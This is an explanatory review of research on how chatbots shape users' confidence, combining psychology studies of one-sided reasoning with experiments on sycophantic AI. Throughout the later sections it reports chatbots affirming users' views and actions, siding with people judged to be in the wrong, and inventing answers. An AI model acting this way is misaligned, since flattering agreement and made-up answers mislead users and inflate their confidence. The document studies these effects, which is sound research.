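*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested whether practice with AI distorts people's predictions about a later test. Its 704 participants predicted how many of six questions they would answer correctly. On average, people in all five groups underestimated themselves, by 0.93 questions if they had practised without AI and by 0.53 if they had practised with an ordinary AI assistant. The groups did not differ significantly. The AI users' predictions were higher relative to their scores, as one would expect if AI inflates self-assessment, but they were also, if anything, more accurate.

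### Answers to questions that the AI gets wrong

People can also show that they know the limits of their knowledge by declining to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments with 3,132 people on whether access to AI changes their willingness to do so. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they didn't know.

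The researchers chose details that seldom appear online so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent an answer. Its answers were almost always wrong. In one experiment with 310 people, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could ask the AI declined 3% of the time. In a later experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the rates were 35% without AI and 1% with it.

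An experiment with 812 people also measured confidence. Half of them gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer.

| Group | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

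Without AI or money at stake, participants' average confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, average confidence was 66 points too high. Having money at stake made people ask the AI a little less often and reject its answers more often, but they were still overconfident. Based on these figures, participants with AI would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for those without it. Fewer people declined to answer in this experiment than in the others, perhaps because asking for a confidence rating encouraged them to guess.

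Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, access to AI reduced correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake. This drop resulted from the choice of questions, so it can't be used to estimate how AI affects accuracy in general. Accuracy would have risen if the AI had been able to answer the questions. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered the film questions correctly, although they all failed on the hardest one, about a character's car.

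Marcoccia and colleagues had a good reason to choose questions that the AI nearly always gets wrong. When an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may simply be relying on it sensibly. They argue that sensible reliance can't explain the change when the AI is nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Someone whose past experience suggests that chatbots get three-quarters of film questions right could reasonably report 76% confidence. She would be badly overconfident on these six questions, even though she would be well calibrated over all the film questions she might ask.

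Some of the results are harder to excuse in this way. Participants with AI gave fewer correct answers than those without it, so some must have given up answers they would have got right alone. An incentive of a few cents also raised accuracy among AI users from 10% to 17%, although the AI's advice was just as bad. Some participants evidently had reasons to doubt the advice but ignored them when no money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people are equally unwilling to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

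The confidence ratings also measured how sure participants were of the answers, not how much they thought they would have known alone. Someone can be 76% sure that a team plays in blue because an AI said so, and still know that she had no idea beforehand. Like the LSAT scores, these ratings are mainly evidence that people trust AI too much.

### Knowledge added to an existing opinion

Participants in these chatbot experiments had no long-standing views about zippers, logic puzzles or the colour of a football kit, so none of the experiments tested opinions that people already held. The manager, by contrast, had watched her team for a year, and the chatbot built its case on a claim she had typed in herself. She may find it harder to separate what she knew from what the chatbot added, because the page contains both.

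A researcher could study this by adapting Ward's test of where answers came from. Managers would list everything they knew about remote work and productivity, then read a page written by a chatbot. A week later, they would mark each of its points as something they already knew or had learned from it. People never list everything they know, so some managers would honestly claim to have known a point missing from their list. A comparison group could mark the same points before reading the page, which would show how often people recognise points they forgot to list.

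This mistake could affect the manager's belief as well as her opinion of herself. She has reason to treat the firm that called its employees back as weak evidence as long as she remembers that a chatbot picked it to support her view. If she comes to think she had always known about the firm, she loses that reason, and the example may seem to her like independent support for what the page says.

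## How collecting reasons for one side raises confidence

All three points on the manager's page support her view. She could have made an equally one-sided list without a chatbot, just by thinking about remote work. Psychologists have studied how this kind of thinking affects confidence since the 1970s, and their findings help separate what a chatbot adds from what people already do on their own.

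### Reasons for and against an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they rely on evidence for their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it. They gave 73 volunteers two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, participants chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

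On the ordinary questions, participants were 72% confident on average and got 63% right, a gap of 9 points. When they had listed reasons, they were 70% confident and got 67% right, a gap of 3 points.

A second experiment tested which reasons made the difference. Its 200 participants answered 30 ordinary questions and then 30 more on which they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons and rated their confidence:

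| Reasons participants wrote | Overconfidence on ordinary questions | Overconfidence after writing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting their answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against their answer | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

None of these changes was statistically significant. But Koriat and colleagues also used a finer measure, which compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. It improved significantly among people asked to write a reason against their answer. These people found the task hard, and 11 of the 66 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons despite the instructions.

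Writing a supporting reason had almost no effect, probably because people had already thought of one. This counts against the idea that a chatbot makes people overconfident simply by stating a reason for their view. If the manager already had informal communication in mind when she put her confidence at 60%, a chatbot's paragraph about it should not change her confidence much.

A page with more or better reasons than she had could still raise her confidence. In the first experiment, Koriat and colleagues had participants rate the strength of each reason. Confidence was closely related to the strength of the first reason given for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) and unrelated to the strength of reasons for the other answer (0.00). People who already favoured an answer may have rated the reasons for it as stronger, so these correlations don't prove that strong reasons made people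 confident. If strong reasons do raise confidence, a chatbot that turned a weak supporting reason into a strong one would make the manager surer, and a sentence about the other side at the bottom of the page would do little to offset that.

*Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) reports that later researchers have had trouble repeating the main result. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) tested a similar method twice. In one experiment, students who wrote two reasons for answers they had rejected were no less confident than other students, at about 61%, but they got 44% of the questions right, compared with 38% for the others. In the other, confidence fell from 68% to 66%, accuracy did not improve, and the drop in overconfidence was too small to be reliable. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) reports that lawyers who listed reasons they might not achieve their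 goals in a case were no better calibrated than other lawyers.

Even when the method works, people may not be weighing the evidence any better. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two simpler explanations: people may split the difference between two opposing answers, or they may feel uncertain and choose an answer in the middle.

Walters and colleagues had more success when they asked people to list information they were missing. This lowered confidence by four or five points in both experiments without reducing accuracy. For example, the manager doesn't know how many projects would have slipped if her team had stayed in the office, and a page of arguments for her side gives her little reason to notice that she doesn't know.

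Some psychologists doubt that one-sided thinking causes overconfidence, because tricky questions and random errors in people's ratings can produce much of the same pattern. Sieck and colleagues tested whether it does by having people judge each answer to a question separately. Confidence and overconfidence both fell, which suggests that people normally fix on one answer and give the other little thought. The researchers think people pick the answer that seems more familiar, search their memories for an explanation of why it is true, and feel more confident the better that explanation is. A chatbot could supply an explanation for them, probably a better one than they would find themselves.

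### Explaining a claim and thinking about it

People also become more confident in a claim when they explain how it could be true. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews experiments in which people explain a possible outcome or imagine it happening, and afterwards think it more likely. Tešić and Hahn likewise write that research consistently shows that an explanation for an event makes people more confident in it.

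Koehler argues that people do the task by temporarily assuming that the claim is true and then checking how well it accounts for what they know. This changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they judge it. The manager might assume that remote work lowers productivity and find that this would account for her two late projects. A client who kept changing the brief might account for them equally well, but she has no reason to think about the client while explaining the effects of remote work. In terms of the likelihood ratio, she has estimated how probable the delays are if her view is true but not how probable they are if it is false.

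Explaining a claim may matter most when people have not yet adopted it, which would reconcile Koehler's conclusion with the finding that writing a supporting reason made no difference. The participants in *Reasons for Confidence* had already chosen an answer, so they were probably treating it as true before they wrote anything. The manager has also long believed that remote work lowers productivity, so explaining the claim again should affect her less than it would someone with no opinion.

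Opinions can become more extreme even when nobody asks for an explanation. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) had 64 students rate how much they liked fictional people described by four or eight adjectives. The students then spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or answering unrelated questions, and rated the person again. After thinking, 52% of their ratings had become more extreme in the original direction, compared with 39% after the unrelated questions.

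Tesser's 1978 explanation, as summarised by Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), is that as people think about something, they make their thoughts about it more consistent with their overall feeling. Someone who likes a person described as "honest" may then imagine that the person is also kind. Tesser and Cowan found the effect only when the description had four adjectives, perhaps because a short description leaves more room to add new impressions. But when the students listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had spent the time thinking did not list more thoughts that fitted their first impression. The evidence for the explanation is therefore indirect.

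The effect on real opinions may be small. In *Message-induced polarization and depolarization* (Min, 2005), a study of attitudes about alcohol and food, thinking about the topic made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing the reasons for them made them slightly less extreme. A chatbot's page might have either effect, depending on whether the manager uses it to dwell on her opinion or to examine the grounds for it. After a year with her team, she is more like the students who read eight adjectives than those who read four, so she may have little left to add by herself, but the chatbot can keep adding details.

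### Confidence in one's own thoughts

How confident people are in their thoughts on one side matters, as well as how many they have. Petty, Briñol and Tormala reported four studies of this in 2002. Participants read a persuasive message and reacted with mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable thoughts. Greater confidence in favourable thoughts made the message more persuasive, and greater confidence in unfavourable thoughts made it less persuasive.

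Researchers measured this confidence in some of the studies and changed it in others. One way to change it is to have people recall times when they felt confident or doubtful about their thoughts. *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility Shape Confirmation Bias*, a study of attitudes to treatments for depression, describes how people who had recalled being confident were surer of the arguments they then gave on a controversial topic than people who had recalled being doubtful. The memories had nothing to do with the topic, so they could not have made the arguments better.

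In *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011) used this idea to reconsider Tesser's results. The older explanation was that people with more time to think form more extreme attitudes because they have more thoughts that fit their attitude. Tormala and colleagues explored whether more time also affects how confident people are in their thoughts.

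This suggests that a chatbot could make the manager surer without giving her any new reason. If she already had a vague sense that her newest employee was learning slowly, she may trust that idea more when she sees it in a well-organised paragraph, and give it more weight in her opinion. But if an unconvincing example made her think "that firm is nothing like ours", anything that raised her confidence in that objection would weaken her opinion.

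Praise could in principle have the same effect as a memory of being confident. If a chatbot calls a user's observation "sharp", the user might trust that observation more. But Rathje and colleagues traced the increase in certainty to one-sided facts, which is evidence against a large role for praise. However, they measured certainty about opinions, not about the individual thoughts behind those opinions.

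### When reasons are hard to find

Research on ease of retrieval, the feeling of how easily something comes to mind, suggests that listing more reasons for a view can make people less sure of it. In 1991 Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence that they were assertive, yet rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. Twelve examples were hard to find, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they could not be very assertive.

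The same could apply to opinions. If the manager tried to list ten ways remote work lowers productivity, she might get stuck after the fourth and begin to wonder whether her case was as good as she had thought.

*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) reports two experiments that tested this with news headlines. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They used three real and three fake headlines that students in a pilot study had found neither clearly believable nor clearly unbelievable. In the first experiment, 128 people wrote either two or six reasons why each headline might be true, or why it might be false, and then rated its credibility from 1 to 9.

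People found it harder to write six reasons than two, with median difficulty ratings of 8.0 and 6.8 out of 9, and took much longer to do it. The number of reasons made no reliable difference to how credible they found the headlines, but the side they argued did. Those who wrote reasons for believing the headlines rated their credibility at 4.9 on average, compared with 3.7 among those who wrote reasons against.

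In the second experiment, 135 people wrote two or six reasons why each headline might be true, and some of them had only 20 seconds per reason. The researchers expected people in a hurry to rely more on how easy the task felt. Six reasons again felt harder than two, but neither the number of reasons nor the time limit reliably changed how credible the headlines seemed. Across both experiments, among participants who did the same task without a time limit, credibility differed by only 0.08 standard deviations between two and six reasons.

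These results do not rule out the effect. Participants found it fairly hard to think of even two reasons, so nobody experienced an easy search. The combined sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. The same paper cites earlier studies in which difficulty did lower belief, including one where people judged whether a candidate in a video was believable. It also cites a large 2021 replication by Groncki and colleagues, which did not find the effect in conditions closer to those of the original research. So far, the evidence is too mixed to assume that struggling to find reasons reliably makes people less confident.

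The effect of arguing one side is easier to see but harder to interpret. People may have changed their minds because of the reasons they wrote, or they may have thought that the researchers expected their ratings to match. No group rated the headlines without writing reasons, but the pilot ratings provide a rough comparison, because the researchers had picked headlines that scored near 5, the midpoint of the scale. People who wrote reasons for believing the headlines also rated them near 5, while people who wrote reasons against them rated them well below it. That fits the finding of Koriat and colleagues that a supporting reason has little effect and an opposing one has more.

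### Ten reasons without effort

A chatbot never seems to struggle. If the manager asks for ten reasons why remote work lowers productivity, she gets all ten within seconds. Together with the research on ease of retrieval, this suggests an argument for why chatbots would make people overconfident:

1. People who look for many reasons find it hard, and the difficulty lowers their confidence.
2. A chatbot supplies many reasons at once, so its users never feel this difficulty.
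3. Users react to the list as if the reasons had come easily to them.

The headline experiments already cast doubt on the first step of the argument that chatbots remove a natural check on confidence. The argument also assumes that people look for many reasons when they think alone, and they seldom seem to. Participants in *Reasons for Confidence* gave an average of 3.2 reasons per question, even though the instructions asked for every possible reason on both sides. In one of the studies by Walters and colleagues, participants could list as many reasons as they liked and gave an average of 2.4. Without a chatbot, the manager would probably have stopped at two or three, well before the search became hard, so losing the check would make little difference.

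Ease of retrieval is a feeling about searching one's own memory, which someone reading a list has not done, so the third step should not treat reading a list like producing one. The reader may find the text easy to read, which can also make a claim seem truer, but that is a different feeling. Reading can raise confidence in other ways. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which people read a case study in four parts and answered questions about it. They became more confident with each part they read, although their accuracy did not significantly improve, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. The case study was not an argument for something they already believed, so the manager's confidence might rise more than theirs did, or less if she already knew most of what the page contained.

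She would also have to overlook that the ease came from the chatbot. Readers discount the difficulty of a text once they attribute it to the typeface, and it should be at least as obvious that ten reasons came quickly because a chatbot produced them. People sometimes credit themselves with what they found on Google, but those who solved law school admission problems with ChatGPT seem to have distinguished its abilities from their own.

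However, the manager might become overconfident even if she knows that the reasons came from the chatbot. She could reason that if it found ten so quickly, there must be many good ones. This would make some sense if a colleague had found them, since people usually find it harder to argue for a weak case. But a chatbot might list ten reasons for the opposite view just as quickly, in which case its speed would be little evidence that her case is strong.

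The argument about effort is therefore weak. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot gives her more and better reasons for her side than the two or three she would have found alone. This explanation doesn't require any special feeling of ease, and it fits the evidence that people are more confident when their supporting reasons are stronger. Some of her added confidence may also be justified, if the reasons are new to her and she allows for how the chatbot chose them.

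### Producing arguments and judging them

In their argumentative theory of reasoning, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, rather than for finding the truth on one's own. People who make arguments want to convince others, so they look for reasons on their own side and don't examine them very hard. People who hear arguments are more demanding because they need to avoid being misled. On this theory, one-sided thinking does little harm in a discussion, where others scrutinize each person's arguments, but more harm when people reason alone.

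*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of how people use AI, suggests that if this theory is right, a chatbot that validates its users instead of challenging them may be especially good at reinforcing what they already believe. But the theory could also support a more hopeful prediction, that the manager will judge the page as critically as she would a colleague's memo because she did not write it. She has no pride invested in its examples, and seeing the whole argument laid out makes gaps easier to spot than they would be in her head.

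There are better reasons to expect her to read the page as if she had written it herself. According to the theory, people listen critically because someone might talk them into something false. The manager already believes the conclusion, so she doesn't feel that anyone is trying to change her mind. She asked for the page because she wanted a case to present, and finding a flaw would only make more work for her. Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. This suggests that the side a chatbot takes affects how people judge it, even though none of its arguments are the user's own. The evidence is suggestive at best, because perceived bias is only an indirect sign of how carefully people read.

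Reading critically may not protect people either. The theory holds that people judge other people's arguments well, but they may judge LLMs' arguments less well. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, LLMs argued against what participants believed, which should have made participants as critical as they were likely to get. The LLMs still convinced most of them, even when arguing for a false answer.

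The manager could also have asked for the best case for each side before deciding what to say at the meeting. She would then have had to compare two arguments that can't both be right, and agreeing with one would no longer have been a reason to stop reading. By asking only for her own side, she left her colleagues to find the objections.

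## Experiments with chatbots that take the user's side

The manager got a one-sided page because she asked for one. If she had only mentioned her view of remote work and asked what the chatbot thought, it would probably still have favored that view. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on how such agreement affects people. Participants talk to a chatbot that either supports or challenges their opinion, and then report how sure they are of it.

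### Why chatbots agree so often

After an LLM has learned to predict text, developers often adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Naveed and Fain cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which human preference data could favour such answers even when they were no more truthful. Batista and Griffiths also attribute chatbots' agreeableness partly to this training.

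Training a model to be friendly can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares ordinary models with versions that the researchers trained to be warmer. The warmer versions' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions, and 11 points higher when the user stated a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France. A developer who only wants a kinder tone may therefore also get a model that agrees with users more.

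### How often chatbots agree

The answer depends on what counts as agreement. Naveed and Fain ran several tests on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from OpenAI, once with no special instructions and once with instructions to put accuracy before agreement:

| What the model did | No special instructions | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the answer that matched the user's stated view (50% would be neutral) | 71.7% | 54.8% |
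| Accepted the user's assumptions without questioning them | 50.5% | 20.3% |
| Told both sides of the same quarrel that they were not at fault | 24.6% | 19.4% |
| Gave a correct final answer after a user kept pressing for a wrong one | 59.6% | 81.9% |

The two versions were about equally accurate, at 54% and 53%, on general-knowledge questions that left out the user's opinion, so the difference between them was in how they responded to the user. Also, when users said that they really liked a piece of work, the ordinary version's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

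Other models behave similarly. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) likewise found no steady improvement in Google's Gemini models. Their average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

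Researchers usually access models through a programming interface, while most people use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek both ways with the same 1,000 prompts and found that the amount of sycophancy differed. A rate measured through the programming interface may therefore be too high or too low for the app.

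Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human judgements on thousands of questions about personal matters. The models affirmed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate was 39% on ordinary requests for advice and zero on one of the other sets of questions.

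That set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Even if the models sided with every poster who was in the right, they would be only about twice as likely to side with those posters as with the ones in the wrong. The tests included GPT-4o and other models that companies have since replaced, so the exact figures are out of date.

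### Political opinions after a short chat

Rathje and colleagues ran the main experiments on political opinions, which they report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. There were three of them, with 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes how they worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. The researchers assigned them to four groups:

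- One group's chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's perspective.
- Another group's chatbot had instructions to question the participant's beliefs and suggest other perspectives.
- A third group used GPT-4o without any special instructions.
- The control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

The control group shows how much ratings change just because people give them twice. According to Iyer, the agreeing chatbot produced the rises mentioned earlier, 2.68 points in extremity and 4.04 points in certainty, while the challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group.

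In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. Rathje and colleagues report that, in all three experiments taken together, chatbots that agreed with people made their views more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that disagreed made them less so.

These changes are small next to the manager's 15 points, although certainty about an attitude and credence in a claim are different measures. Many Americans have also heard the arguments about gun control for years, so a few minutes with a chatbot probably would not move them far. The manager has read only a few articles about remote work, so a page of arguments could affect her more.

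The ordinary version of GPT-4o did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. The experiments are still relevant to normal use, even though few people's chatbots have secret instructions to validate them. The manager gave her chatbot much the same instruction when she asked it to develop her view, and in that respect her page resembles the agreeing chatbot's replies more than the ordinary one's. But she was in a better position than the participants to discount what she read, because she knew what she had asked for and they did not know what the researchers had told the chatbot to do.

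### Facts without compliments

An agreeing chatbot could make people surer of their view in at least two ways. It tells them that the view is reasonable, and it gives them facts that support it. The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues separated the two. Its 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot either agreed or disagreed with them, and either provided facts about the topic or did not.

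When using facts, the agreeing chatbot might tell a supporter of gun control about a study that linked stricter laws to fewer deaths. When not using facts, it might tell her that her concern for public safety is understandable and that many people share it. The disagreeable chatbot might cite a study with the opposite result, or just ask whether she had considered how gun owners feel.

When the chatbots provided facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when the chatbots provided no facts. Rathje and colleagues therefore attributed the changes in attitudes to one-sided facts, and concluded that validation explained only why people enjoyed talking to the agreeing chatbot.

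So a page without compliments could still make the manager more confident. Asking the chatbot to stop flattering her would do little good if it kept selecting facts that support her side.

The difference between the agreeing and disagreeable chatbots could arise because the first made people's views more extreme, because the second made them less extreme, or both. The experiment found no difference between the chatbots that gave no facts, but validation could still have had an effect too small to detect. Replies with facts were probably also longer, and length alone can raise confidence, so the facts may not explain the whole effect.

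Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in everyday and economic decisions. Across tasks and chatbots, they compared how much the chatbot flattered participants, how much it agreed with them and what share of its arguments supported their initial leaning. The share of supporting arguments best predicted whether a conversation pushed people further toward that leaning, and flattery was the worst predictor. The study did not vary the three separately, but its results agree with those of Rathje and colleagues, who used very different questions.

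A study of spoken conversations also separated what a chatbot argued from how it treated the user. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their views. Some chatbots had instructions to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, others that it had gone too far, and the rest had no assigned position.

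Compared with the control group, opinions moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" with the first chatbot and 0.38 points towards "too far" with the second. Another LLM judged whether each conversation was sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot either reinforced the user's opinion without really challenging it or softened its disagreement so much that the opinion went uncontested. It classified 87% to 98% of conversations as sycophantic, depending on the group. Sycophancy was unrelated to how much people's opinions changed, but users in sycophantic conversations tended to be in a better mood, feel more strongly that the chatbot shared their views, and believe it had been persuasive.

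So a chatbot's manner may affect how persuasive it seems more than how persuasive it is. But only about one conversation in ten was free of sycophancy, which makes an effect hard to detect, and Frantzi and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to sycophantic or non-sycophantic conversations. They also measured participants' views on feminism but not how certain participants were of them, so they would have missed a change in certainty alone.

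### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues studied a different kind of belief, the belief that one was in the right in a quarrel. In two of their experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum, where users had judged the person in that position to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants in all three experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship.

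| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, endorsed compared with criticised | Willingness to repair, endorsed compared with criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller in real quarrels, perhaps because people knew more about them and had already made up their minds. Even there, the average rating was about 4.2 with the critical chatbot and 5.2 with the endorsing one. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

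The first experiment is especially relevant to the manager because it varied tone separately from content. Half of the replies sounded warm and human, and the other half sounded neutral and machine-like. Whether a reply took the participants' side made a large difference to how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to make amends, but its tone made no significant difference to either. The second experiment found that people were just as susceptible when they believed the reply came from an AI as when they thought a person had written it, even though they trusted the AI reply less.

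The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the replies' effect, though the analysis was exploratory. If so, the effect resembles that of one-sided facts. Someone who forgot a friend's birthday and reads only about her own busy schedule has less reason to think about how the friend felt.

The comparison exaggerates what an agreeing chatbot does by itself. Participants read either support or criticism, so a two-point gap could come from support raising their ratings, criticism lowering them, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered adding neutral replies but found that people often read these as approval. The manager might likewise take a balanced page about remote work as support if the chatbot didn't tell her she was wrong.

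### When the chatbot disagrees

Disagreement from an AI made people less sure of their views in the political conversations. But in an experiment by Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) with 482 people, agreement from an AI raised participants' confidence in a choice they had made, while disagreement did not significantly lower it.

Several explanations could reconcile these findings. The experiment with 482 people was much smaller than the political ones and could have missed a modest drop. People may also defend a choice they have just made differently from how they defend an opinion on abortion. Or they may dismiss a chatbot that disagrees with them as biased, though participants in the political experiments saw such a chatbot as biased and still became less certain.

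Naveed and Fain's study suggests that disagreement may make a few people less confident while barely changing average confidence. The average rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four versions of their chatbot, which ranged from one that put accuracy first to one that put agreement above accuracy. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% of those with the ordinary one.

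That contrast is uncertain. After Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, the overall difference between the four versions in how often confidence fell was just short of statistical significance. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so the general rise in confidence may have come simply from discussing the topic.

Disagreement can also change minds when backed by arguments. In the spoken conversations about feminism, the chatbot that argued for "not far enough" had its largest effect on people who initially disagreed. When it argued for "too far", it addressed the reasons of people who disagreed in only 24.5% of its conversations with them, and it moved opinions less. A challenge that engages with the manager's reasons would therefore probably do more than one that only expresses doubt, although this comparison involved only one topic and one model.

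### How people rate a chatbot that agrees

Users are less likely to discount an agreeing chatbot's arguments if they think it has good judgment. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with an AI assistant. They assigned each assistant a position and an extroverted or introverted personality. Participants rated assistants that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Sharing their personality made little or no difference, except that introverts rated the introverted assistant as less competent.

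People judge an assistant's arguments partly by what they already believe, so it can seem more competent merely because it agrees with them. Judging this way is reasonable up to a point. Someone who is nearly sure that 13 × 17 is 221 should think less of an adviser who gets a different answer. But if a manager thinks better of a chatbot because it agrees with her about remote work, and then becomes more confident about remote work because such a good chatbot agrees, she has counted her own opinion as evidence for itself.

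Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the chatbot that took their side as "objective" or "fair", and that those who thought it more objective were more strongly affected by its support.

Open flattery seems to win less trust than quiet agreement. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied whether a chatbot adapted its position to the user's and whether it was complimentary. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, agreement without flattery increased trust, while people's attitudes to self-driving cars, the topic they discussed, hardly changed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) developed a questionnaire on how sycophantic a chatbot seems. Users distinguished uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and the more obsequious a chatbot seemed, the less they trusted it. A plain, well-argued response would give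 users little reason for suspicion.

People also like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's participants gave the ordinary chatbot and the two sycophantic versions similar ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust. They rated the accuracy-first version lower, with 3.7 out of 5 for trust compared with 4.3 for the ordinary one. These results fit the idea that current chatbots already agree about as much as people want. They also suggest that a company could displease users by making its chatbot more critical, though users may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement with them.

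Telling people that a chatbot tends to agree with them may not reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The manager could likewise know that her chatbot tends to agree with her and still give its arguments full weight.

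### How far the findings apply to a page of arguments

Most of these experiments compared chatbots that took different sides. None kept the reasons the same and varied only how well the chatbot expressed them. The closest comparison was between warm and neutral replies to quarrels. Tone had no significant effect, but both kinds of reply were fluent. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about one-sided reasons than about articulate ones.

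Many of the agreeing chatbots were instructed to agree, and these instructions matter. Conlon and Schwardmann added one sentence to their ordinary chatbot's instructions, telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. This raised the share of its arguments that supported the participant from 62% to 77%. They then asked participants how sure they were that the best choice lay on the side they had first favoured. Compared with no conversation, the more sycophantic chatbot moved the opposing camps 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this measure, while the ordinary chatbot did not move them apart.

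After talking with the more sycophantic chatbot, the two camps made choices about as far apart as without a conversation. The chatbot made people surer of their side without making them act on it more strongly, much as the manager became surer without changing her opinion about a return to the office. Its instructions also resemble her request. But only 77% of its arguments supported the participant and the rest went against them, while every point on the manager's page was on her side.

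Her page also differs from these conversations in form. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots usually replied in about two sentences and wrote around 160 words in a whole conversation. A full page would contain several times as many words and could set out its reasons in order, with examples. If the effect comes from supporting arguments, it should be larger for the page. But participants in the conversations could raise a worry and get an answer, which might be more reassuring than a page that covers only the points the chatbot chose.

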